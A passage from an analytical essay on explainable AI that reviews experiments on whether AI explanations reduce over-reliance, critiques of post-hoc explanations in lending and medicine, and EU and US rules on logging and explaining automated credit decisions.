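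Fok and Weld reach a similar conclusion from the literature as a whole. They argue that an explanation helps decision-makers only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, whether or not it also helps them understand the AI's reasoning. Both worked on the study of reviews and logic questions, so their theory is partly an attempt to explain their own disappointing results.

Most of the evidence fits the idea that explanations help people catch wrong outputs when they let people check the answer. The highlighted words in a beer review support the AI's label, but a reader still has to read the rest to find out whether the reviewer changed their mind. The apartment model's coefficients show how it calculated a price, but not whether the price is right. In the maze, by contrast, a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is correct.

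By this standard, "Income: -0.4" is not much use to Marsh because, even if it is faithful, it doesn't help anyone check whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. A display that put the income the model received beside the applicant's payslip would be more useful, since Marsh could spot a mistyped figure in seconds. For the email agent, showing the owner's name beside each attachment would do more to prevent a misdirected statement than a paragraph about why the agent chose the file.

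Fok and Weld add that in most tasks people cannot easily verify an AI's answer, whatever the explanation. For example, nobody can confirm in advance whether a borrower will default next year. A reviewer can check the prediction's inputs and compare the case with similar past ones, but those checks catch only some kinds of error.

The main weakness of the theory is that it is hard to prove wrong. If an explanation fails to help, someone can always say afterwards that it did not make checking easy enough. The maze experiments avoid this problem by varying, in advance, how much effort checking takes, but the researchers also built every explanation so that it would expose a wrong answer. A real explainability module may not do that. It may highlight plausible evidence for a wrong output, and an explanation that is easy to check and looks fine could then make people less likely to catch the error.

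An organisation can also force people to think, for instance by making them wait before they see the AI's advice. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, a study of such measures found that they reduced acceptance of wrong advice but also of correct advice. People performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so user satisfaction is another poor guide to performance.

### Explanations written by language models

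Language models explain their answers fluently whether or not the answers are correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who read them. People who saw the model's default explanations overestimated how often it was right, as *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports. Longer explanations also made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. The gap between people's confidence and the model's narrowed when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's uncertainty, which suggests that people were persuaded partly by tone.

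Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked people general-knowledge questions and gave them answers from a language model. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, much as explanation A does in the hypothetical lending example. Reliance on incorrect answers fell when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both findings fit the verification theory, because readers can open a source, and they can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject.

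*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports some contrary evidence. In its test, 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another, with and without explanations from a language model. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But the result does not separate the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. If the model was usually right, the volunteers could have improved by copying each explanation's conclusion, and their increased confidence would then be a warning sign on the questions it got wrong.

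### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of text that a language model can show with its answer. Their participants were high-school graduates, and the problems came from India's entrance exam for elite engineering colleges. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation in maths, physics or chemistry but could not easily solve the problem without it.

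Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four correct and four wrong, and had to say whether each answer was correct. They earned 25 cents for every right judgement on top of $3. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with the model's raw reasoning text;
- the answer with a summary of that reasoning;
- the answer with an argument that it was correct, which another model wrote afterwards;
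- the answer with arguments both for and against it.

In one of the paper's examples, the answer to a calculus problem is right. The argument in favour works through the solution, while the argument against mostly lists mistakes that somebody might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who can't solve the problem might still notice that the argument in favour is much more specific.

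Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". They also write that both significantly increased "false trust" compared with no explanation, but their results do not support this claim. They define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person judged correct.

| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Right judgements |
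|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

False trust was highest for people who saw no explanation. The researchers put this down to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other conditions came from the same pool and had the same limits. (Some figures differ slightly elsewhere in the paper, where acceptance of correct answers is 60.9% with the answer alone and 76.0% with raw reasoning.)

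People who saw the raw reasoning accepted more answers, as the paper claims, but nearly all of the additional answers they accepted were correct. They accepted wrong answers at the same rate as people who saw no explanation, so the reasoning modestly improved their judgement rather than persuading them indiscriminately. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers, and the increase for wrong answers was under four percentage points.

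People accepted more correct answers and rejected more wrong ones when they saw arguments for and against the answer than when they saw the answer alone. A summary of the reasoning also did both, by smaller margins, although the paper says that only the arguments for and against did.

All of these differences are uncertain. The paper's statistical tests compare each condition only with the for-and-against condition. They never compare reasoning text or one-sided arguments with the no-explanation condition, which would be necessary to support the paper's headline claim. A rough calculation from the published rates, treating every judgement as independent, puts the effect of raw reasoning on correct answers at about 15 percentage points, give or take 13. For wrong answers, the estimated effect is zero, give or take 14. Raw reasoning could therefore have raised or lowered over-reliance by a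 fair amount without the study detecting it.

Two of the 12 tests of people's judgements were significant. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 1.7 times as high with a one-sided argument as with arguments on both sides (p = 0.017). People who saw only the answer also made fewer correct judgements than those who saw both sides (p = 0.032). The second result is fragile because a simpler comparison in the same paper gives a difference of 7.3 points with a 95% interval from -2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero.

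Each participant got eight problems, four that were the same for everyone and four drawn at random for that person. On the shared problems, differences between conditions could not come from some people getting easier questions. The main results pool both sets. The statistical model allows for differences between problems, but results for the shared problems alone would be a useful check.

The study therefore provides some evidence that a two-sided explanation is safer than a one-sided one, but it doesn't establish that two-sided explanations reduce over-reliance compared with showing the answer alone. Bansal and colleagues, who had about four times as many people per condition, found no significant gain in accuracy from highlighting the evidence for both labels. However, their comparison group saw a confidence score, which may already have provided some of the same warning.

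Participants were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They were most likely to say that the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer (83% of responses), even though a different model had written it afterwards. They said this least often about the raw reasoning (57%), the only text the model had produced while working out its answer. When participants found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not. Feeling that they had understood was evidently not a sign that they had judged well, though this doesn't prove that clear text causes bad judgements, because participants did not choose at random which texts to find helpful.

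### From experiments to a working lender

Most of these studies used online workers who spent less than half an hour on an unfamiliar task. A loan officer who works with one model for years might learn which of its explanations tend to accompany mistakes, or might stop reading the explanations. A 20-minute experiment can't show which would happen, and the clinicians' results come from a survey in which each clinician saw nine cases.

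The error rates were also artificial. The AI was wrong on 20% of the mazes, 16% of the beer and book reviews, and half of the exam problems. Researchers need frequent errors to measure over-reliance with a manageable number of participants, but people who see a wrong answer every few minutes have a reason to stay alert. If the lender's model is clearly wrong about one application in 100, a reviewer could go days without seeing a mistake and may accept the next one.

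The experiments also do not test every use of an explanation. In most of them, people judged one output at a time and could not probe the system. The engineer who found that an address field was full of clerical errors was looking for faults in a model, and had time to investigate and the means to rerun it. The evidence against explanations is strongest for quick review of individual decisions, which is the setting where organisations most often rely on a person to catch errors.

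The lender can test its own reviewers by adding to their queue old applications that it knows the model got wrong. It would show explanations to a random half of the reviewers and compare how many of the wrong recommendations each half accepts. It would also have to include old applications that the model got right, because otherwise an explanation that makes reviewers reject everything would look like a success. To detect a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40%, it would need roughly 400 wrong recommendations for each half. That is a lot of planted cases for a small lender, though a large one could spread them over several months.

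The audit log would need a few more fields to support such a test. The entry for the refused loan records that Marsh confirmed it at 14:52, but not when Marsh opened the file, which explanation was on the screen, or what Marsh would have decided before seeing the score. If the lender recorded the reviewer's initial judgement in each case, it could count how often the model's advice changed a right decision into a wrong one. Reviewers would also have to form their own view first, which seemed to help people notice the odd apartments in New York.

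## The argument against relying on post-hoc explanations, and the replies

Marsh needs an explanation that exposes the model's mistakes. The refused applicant has a different use for one. She wants to find out whether the lender had acceptable grounds for refusing her, and to challenge the refusal if it did not. Critics of post-hoc explanations argue that they are unfit for this purpose, and their argument comes down to four premises:

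1. A post-hoc explanation is a second account of the decision, and it matches the model only in part.
2. The person who receives it cannot tell where the match fails.
3. Holding someone to account for a decision requires the actual grounds of that decision.
4. The party that supplies the explanation chooses the method and has an interest in the result.

The critics conclude that such explanations cannot carry accountability.

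*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that no explanation fully matches a black-box model and that people should use models they can read instead. *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) and *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) make related arguments about medicine. The premise about interests comes from *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022). *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies to the medical critics.

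### Incomplete or false

Rudin argues that explanations "must be wrong" because an explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. She mainly means surrogates, which are simpler models fitted to the black box's outputs. A surrogate that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%.

A surrogate can also predict a model's outputs well while relying on different features from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race to predict the scores even if COMPAS never used it. Rudin would call such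 a surrogate a "summary of predictions" rather than an explanation.

Her general argument does not show that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation simpler than the model always leaves something out but need not be false. For example, "With £3,000 more income, you would have been accepted" describes one property of version 4.2 of the lender's model, and the lender can confirm it by running the model. However, a simpler surrogate presented as a description of the whole model will be wrong for some inputs.

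Hatherley and colleagues add that even a false explanation can be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally untrue, and in one experiment they cite, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its inputs. They call this functional understanding. A doctor who learns that a risk score rises steeply with age knows something useful about the score, even if the real curve is less smooth. The comparison with science is imperfect because physicists usually know when they can safely ignore friction, while a doctor may not know which patients the rough description fails for.

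### Finding the errors

If a surrogate predicts that the lender would accept an applicant whom the lender refused, the error is easy to find. It is much harder to notice that a surrogate has predicted a refusal on the wrong grounds.

Rudin concludes that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, people can trust neither the explanations nor the model. The conclusion about the model goes too far, since a poor explanation may describe an excellent model. But the worry about explanations is reasonable when nobody knows how often they fail. Ghassemi and colleagues complain that explanations come without performance guarantees and that researchers rarely test them (quoted in Deborah Mayo's blog post *The AI/ML Wars*, 2022). Babic and colleagues point out that changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation, and that even experts may be unable to say why.

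An explanation can look normal even when the model has learned nothing. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on a standard breast cancer dataset to 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. In some of their examples, the two classifiers' SHAP values are hard to tell apart. They did not measure how often readers would confuse the two sets of values, but a patient given only one set would have nothing to compare it with.

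The reply is that this premise depends on access, since an engineer can check an explanation by rerunning the model. Babic and colleagues would extend some of this access to users by letting them request outputs for different inputs. Their example is a decision aid that a doctor and expectant parents use together to see how various uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitating an extremely premature baby.

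Bordt and colleagues turn this reply into a further objection, arguing that an examiner who can query the model no longer needs the explanation and should test the decisions directly, for example by comparing refusal rates between groups. They call explanations "useless" in this situation, which seems too strong. In the study of chest X-rays, attribution maps gave the researchers candidates to test, and Mayo suggests that explanation methods might be most valuable for this kind of probing. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods. They mainly insist that the examiner, rather than the lender, should design and run the tests.

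### Whether accountability needs the actual grounds

Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can make it harder to trace a mistake to its source, because they can give people a plausible but false account of what caused it. They call the result "ersatz understanding". Tracing a mistake is harder still when a system contains several black boxes, because the investigator has to combine several partial explanations.

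Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' stated reasons also often differ from the process that led to their judgement, yet hospitals rely on experts. They also argue that a good justification need not be the real reason. A manager might reject an improvement to the company's computers because he fears for his own role, but cite the budget. If the company really is short of money, the budget is still a good reason to reject the proposal.

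They concede in a footnote, however, that such a justification cannot reliably guide action, because the manager would still say no if the money appeared. This is a serious problem for the refused applicant. If the lender cites her income but the model lowered her score because of her phone, she could spend a year earning more and be refused again.

Bordt and colleagues explain why the comparison with people works better in some settings than in others. People come to trust an expert over a long exchange in which they can ask questions, consult someone else and find out later whether the expert was right. An expert who gives false reasons risks losing that trust. A lender that sends an applicant one letter risks much less by giving false reasons. The position of a clinician who uses the same system every week is closer to that of someone consulting a human expert, but only if somebody tests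 the explanations.

The medical critics do not always ask for the actual grounds for a model's output. Mayo quotes Ghassemi and colleagues, who compare AI models with paracetamol. Scientists still have competing theories of how the drug works, but doctors prescribe it because many randomised trials have shown it to be safe and effective. Ghassemi and colleagues want hospitals to validate AI models just as rigorously, with internal and external data, and Babic and colleagues want more clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. If such testing is enough, a hospital can be accountable for a system whose reasoning nobody understands.

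But a trial measures how well a system performs across many patients, and cannot show that it decided any one patient's case on fair grounds. Babic and colleagues recognise this in a hypothetical case where an AI system predicts kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. In that case they would use a model built to be readable, and would accept some loss of accuracy. The premise therefore holds for disputes about fairness, such as the one between the applicant and the lender, but is much weaker for disputes about whether a system works.

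### When the lender chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues describe a company debugging its own model as a cooperative context, because the company wants the most informative explanation it can get. In an adversarial context, such as a disputed loan, the lender knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it. Bordt and colleagues worry that the lender can choose among many defensible explanations, and that nobody can show it chose the wrong one.

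Some of their examples show how much room there is:

- With a common type of black-box model trained on the German Credit data, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.
- In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to everybody moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

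A regulator could narrow the lender's choices by fixing the explanation method, its settings and the reference group in advance. But the lender would still choose the model, and an examiner would find it hard to fault an accurate model on the grounds that a different one would have produced more revealing explanations.

A dishonest provider can abuse this freedom by making explanations that hide the feature that decided the outcome. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, call this abuse fairwashing and define it as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values".

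### What one explanation cannot prove

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that a user who sees only one explanation cannot tell whether it is false. The title refers to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes.

In their setting, the model runs on the provider's computers, and a user submits her details and receives a decision with a reason. The provider can legitimately base the decision on some of these details and would want to hide any use of the others. The user can check that the reason is true of her and fits the decision. If a lender says that it refuses anyone who earns under £25,000, she can confirm that she earns less than that and was refused, but not that the lender refuses everyone else who does.

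For any one decision, some honest model that uses only the legitimate fields would have given the applicant the same answer and the same reason. Her evidence would therefore be identical whether or not the lender was honest, so no test of the answer and explanation alone can show her that the lender ignored the forbidden fields. This does not mean that the explanation is probably false.

Comparing several cases can show that it did not. Call the model C, the legitimate fields p and the hidden fields h. An incoherent pair consists of two applications with the same legitimate fields and different decisions:

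```
C(p, h1) ≠ C(p, h2)
```

A model uses the hidden fields if and only if two inputs that differ only in those fields can get different decisions. If two applicants differ only in age and the lender accepts just one of them, the model must have used age, whatever reason the lender gave. Anti-discrimination groups test nightclubs the same way, by sending people who differ only in the relevant characteristic.

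An explanation is easiest to compare with other applicants' results when it states a rule. "We refuse anyone who earns under £25,000" is false if the lender has accepted someone who earns £20,000. "Income: -0.4" does not conflict with any other applicant's result, so it is much harder for an examiner to check.

An examiner could find every incoherent pair by trying every possible application, but a form with just 20 yes-or-no questions has more than a million versions. To see how hard a partial search would be, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the German Credit data. They treated four fields as hidden (employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combined field for sex and status) and swapped them between real profiles.

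Swapping all four fields changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, but swapping only sex and status changed it in 0.27%. By the paper's estimate, a user would need about 160 pairs to be 99% confident of finding a changed decision in the first case and 2,555 in the second. If each pair is an independent draw, the average rates imply fewer, about 106 and 1,700. Either way, one applicant could not test enough pairs, and a provider can block outsiders who send too many queries. A regulator with direct access to the model could run thousands of pairs quickly.

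### Models that people can read

Rudin's alternative is to avoid the problem by using a model whose form lets people follow how it reaches each output. One of her examples predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS derived these rules from data:

| Rule, applied in order | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 20 and male | Arrest |
| Aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
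| More than three prior offences | Arrest |
| Anyone else | No arrest |

An interpretable model is its own explanation, so nobody has to choose a convention for producing one, and the explanation cannot differ from what the model computes. If the model uses age and sex to predict arrest, a 19-year-old man can see exactly why it predicts his. He may well object that neither is something he did, and he doesn't need to hire an expert to do so.

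COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of the forms will contain an error. With 130 answers per form and independent errors, about 73% of forms would contain at least one.

The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that they must be, particularly when each field in the data already has a clear meaning, as on an application form. On records from Broward County, Florida, the rules in the table had similar error rates to COMPAS. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team find mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

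These examples support Rudin's view about data from forms and records better than they support a general claim. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Its failure to beat three rules is therefore evidence against paying for a secret score, but not much evidence about neural networks. Babic and colleagues accept that simple models can do as well as complex ones on a small number of patient records, but not on images or genetic sequences. For a neural network that detects irregular heart rhythms, they would put accuracy before understanding. Rudin thinks designers can make image models partly readable without losing accuracy, and says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box.

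A readable model can also be a bad one. Mayo describes a model that Duke University used to choose breast cancer patients' chemotherapy before anyone had properly validated it. She doubts that it counts as a black box, and one of its faults was that its creators had left out data points because they did not fit. A reader of her post adds that decision trees are easy to follow but often change when retrained on new data, so they are a shaky justification for any one decision.

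However, people can challenge a bad rule if they can see it. In 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams in England, an algorithm gave students grades based partly on their schools' past results, which favoured richer schools. Students found out and protested. Brookings cites the case to show that understanding a biased system does not create trust in it. The students also did not need a post-hoc explanation to challenge their grades, because they knew the actual grounds.

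Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how well readable models perform on the same task. Either requirement would probably need legal force, because readable models take expert time to build and a vendor that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell a three-rule model that anyone can copy.

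Neither proposal offers a readable replacement for a large language model. No short list of rules can draft an email or interpret a customer's question, so an organisation that insists on a fully readable system would have to give up the language model. It could instead keep the model and make only the most consequential step readable. For the email agent, ordinary software could block any file whose recorded owner is not the recipient. The company could then give the actual reason for every blocked email, although the agent's choice of file would remain unexplained. Similarly, a lender could use a language model to copy figures from payslips and calculate the score with a separate model that people can read. This approach does not work when the language model's judgement is the whole product, as in a summary of a patient's history.

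### The developer, the clinician and the applicant

The premises fare differently depending on who uses the explanation.

| Premise | Developer debugging | Clinician deciding | Applicant contesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation matches the model only in part | True, but tolerable | True | True |
| The user cannot tell where the match fails | Mostly false | Mostly true | True |
| The user needs the actual grounds | True, but she can test for them | Often false | True |
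| The supplier has an interest in the result | Usually false | Partly true | True |

The argument fails for a developer, who can rerun the model whenever an explanation looks doubtful and loses only an afternoon to a false lead. Bordt and colleagues explicitly accept the use of post-hoc explanations for debugging, and Babic and colleagues accept them as a source of ideas for researchers to test. This changes if the developer shows the same explanations to a committee that decides whether to approve her model, because she then has an interest in what they show.

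A clinician mostly needs to know whether the output is right for this patient, and an explanation can help with that even if it does not describe the model perfectly. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher with highlighted X-rays than with the black-box system alone. In the larger survey of hospital clinicians, however, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model.

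Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions, especially alongside information about who built the system, how reliable it is and where it tends to fail. That additional information seems to provide most of the justification. If a patient asks why the hospital relied on the system, validation evidence is a better answer than a highlighted X-ray. The hospital and the vendor also have partly different interests, as the dispute over Epic's sepsis model showed.

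All four premises hold for the applicant. She has one explanation, cannot query the model, needs the real grounds for the refusal, and depends on the lender to explain them. A counterfactual is still more useful to her than "Income: -0.4", because it commits the lender to a claim she can test. If she reapplies with £3,000 more income and nothing else has changed, another refusal would show that the explanation was false or that the lender had changed the model or the threshold.

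To contest the original decision, she needs an examiner with access to version 4.2 and the log. The lender's explanation may give the examiner a place to start, but the examiner should also test the fields it does not mention.

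## What the law requires to be logged and explained

An examiner can test the lender's explanation only if the lender has kept the records and has to hand them over. In the European Union, the AI Act governs the logs, and both it and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, provide a right to an explanation. US law has given refused borrowers the right to be told why since the 1970s. For this comparison, suppose the refused applicant lives in the EU.

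### Logging duties in the AI Act

The Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, exam grading and judging whether people are creditworthy, so it covers the loan model. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An agent that emails customers their statements probably falls under neither annex, so the Act probably does not require logs for it.

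*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks from the system or substantial changes to it, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and monitoring its everyday operation.

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit models, and its three purposes all concern how a system behaves over time. A lender could therefore arguably comply with a log that helps engineers notice drift but doesn't hold enough to reconstruct one refusal. The lender would not have to record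 that Marsh reviewed the case.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI share high-risk work, logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough to comply. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, and proposes a minimum record of the interaction between person and system. Such a record would improve the log, but the wording of Article 12 does not clearly require it.

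The duty to keep the logs depends on who controls them. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own model is both. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* page, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same rule for deployers.

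Six months is short for a dispute about credit. If the lender refused the applicant on 3 March and she complained in October, the lender might already have lawfully deleted the log. Banks and other regulated financial institutions instead keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires, so their retention periods depend on that law.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If Marsh had no power to overturn the refusal, the lender would be in breach. The log need not record this, so an inspector would have to learn it from job descriptions or interviews.

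### Application dates after the 2026 Omnibus

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026) reports took effect on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

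| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Many older systems will remain exempt for longer, because under the amended Article 111 the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the lender put version 4.2 into service in 2026 and did not significantly change its design, it could still use it to refuse people loans in 2029 without having to meet Article 12. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

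This gives companies a reason to put systems into service before the deadline and then avoid redesigning them. It also makes version records legally important, because a regulator deciding whether a later version counts as a significant change would need to know what the lender changed and when.

### Standards for AI logs

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards. If a provider follows a harmonised European standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The provider can comply in other ways, but then has to show that its solution meets those requirements.

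The main international project on logging is ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, which the two standards bodies circulated as a draft in 2025. It sets out common capabilities and requirements for recording events in AI systems, and an information model, a shared description of what an event record contains. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have also worked on a standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. An international standard creates the legal presumption only if the European bodies adopt it and the EU lists it.

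The standards have taken longer than legislators expected. The Omnibus lists this delay among its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Verma and colleagues found similar gaps in auditing practice. They report that developers often treat documentation as optional, that the requirements for keeping it up to date are unclear, and that the Act contains no specific rules or techniques for making a system explainable to an auditor.

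A shared format would help examiners compare logs from several lenders, but it would not determine which fields a particular dispute needs.

### Two European rights to an explanation

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer if three conditions hold. The deployer must have based a decision on an Annex III system's output, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover systems that run critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply.

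The explanation must be "clear and meaningful". It must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements", a term the Act does not define. A lender might answer that its model scored the applicant below the threshold and that an employee confirmed the refusal. That describes the system's role but would not tell the applicant why she scored 1.0.

The GDPR gives people an older right, under Article 15, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, at least when the decision is based solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. Marsh's part in the refusal therefore matters. If Marsh only clicked "confirm", the applicant can argue that the decision was automated in substance. If Marsh weighed the case, the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 still could, because it covers any decision based on the system's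 output.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed this gap in 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a lender could avoid the GDPR by putting a person at the end of the process.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that this may limit its practical effect. That seems right for purely automated refusals, and the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive will limit the effect further from 20 November 2026, when consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing will be able to ask for a human review and an explanation of the logic. Article 86 may matter more in areas such as hiring and education, where people usually make the final decision and no similar directive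 exists.

It is also unclear whether Article 86 already applies, and courts will probably have to decide. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave its start date as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies against assuming that every deadline has moved. However, one of the postponed sections contains the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can claim an explanation of its decisions under Article 86 until then.

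### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In the leading case on the GDPR right, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. She asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the credit-scoring company that made the assessment, how it had reached that result. An Austrian court found that the company had neither given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor adequately explained why it could not. When she tried to have that ruling enforced, another court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

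On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to obtain a specific result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must allow them to understand which of their data the company used and how, so that they can express their point of view and contest the decision.

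Sending the person a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual such as "With £3,000 more income, you would have been accepted" does this.

"Income: -0.4" fits the ruling less well. It shows which item of data had an effect and in which direction, but she cannot tell from it what would have changed the result. A more serious difficulty is that the words "actually applied" amount to a legal demand for faithfulness, which a post-hoc module may not be able to meet. If the module attributed her phone's effect to her income, the lender would have given her a false account of its logic, possibly without knowing it. The Court did not set a test for detecting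 this, or explain which counterfactual a company should choose when there are many.

Companies often refuse to explain a score by claiming that the method is a trade secret. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would endanger such a secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's data.

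The applicant may still never see the formula, but an official can compare the lender's explanation with the material it is based on, which a letter alone would not allow.

### Credit refusals in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a US lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice, usually within 30 days. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This duty applies however the lender reached its decision, so nobody has to establish whether Marsh's review was genuine.

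Under Regulation B, a lender cannot simply state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, an answer a European lender might try to give under Article 86. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The notice can still be very short. A lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

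The commentary also accepts two ways of choosing the principal reasons when a lender uses a credit score. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for people who only just passed. The choice of reference group can change which reasons the lender gives. Suppose that people who just pass score 1.5 on average, that the overall average is 1.7, and that the difference is due entirely to their lower incomes.

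| Reference group | Effect of income | Effect of recent address change | Applicant's total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, average 1.7 | -0.4 | -0.3 | -0.7 |
| Applicants who just pass, average 1.5 | -0.2 | -0.3 | -0.5 |

Her income is the main reason under the first method, and her address change is the main reason under the second. Both methods are lawful, and she would not learn from the notice which one the lender had used.

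The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that lenders could not use a model so opaque that they were unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. It also noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In 2023, it warned lenders against picking the closest reason on a sample form when the actual reason was not listed.

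The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so its earlier circulars are no longer a reliable guide to what it will enforce. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons does not depend on the circulars, but without them a lender might face less pressure to prove that its reasons are accurate.

US lenders must generally keep the application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the applicant. This record is narrower than an AI log, but lenders must keep it for more than four times the AI Act's minimum retention period.

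### What the refused applicant can obtain

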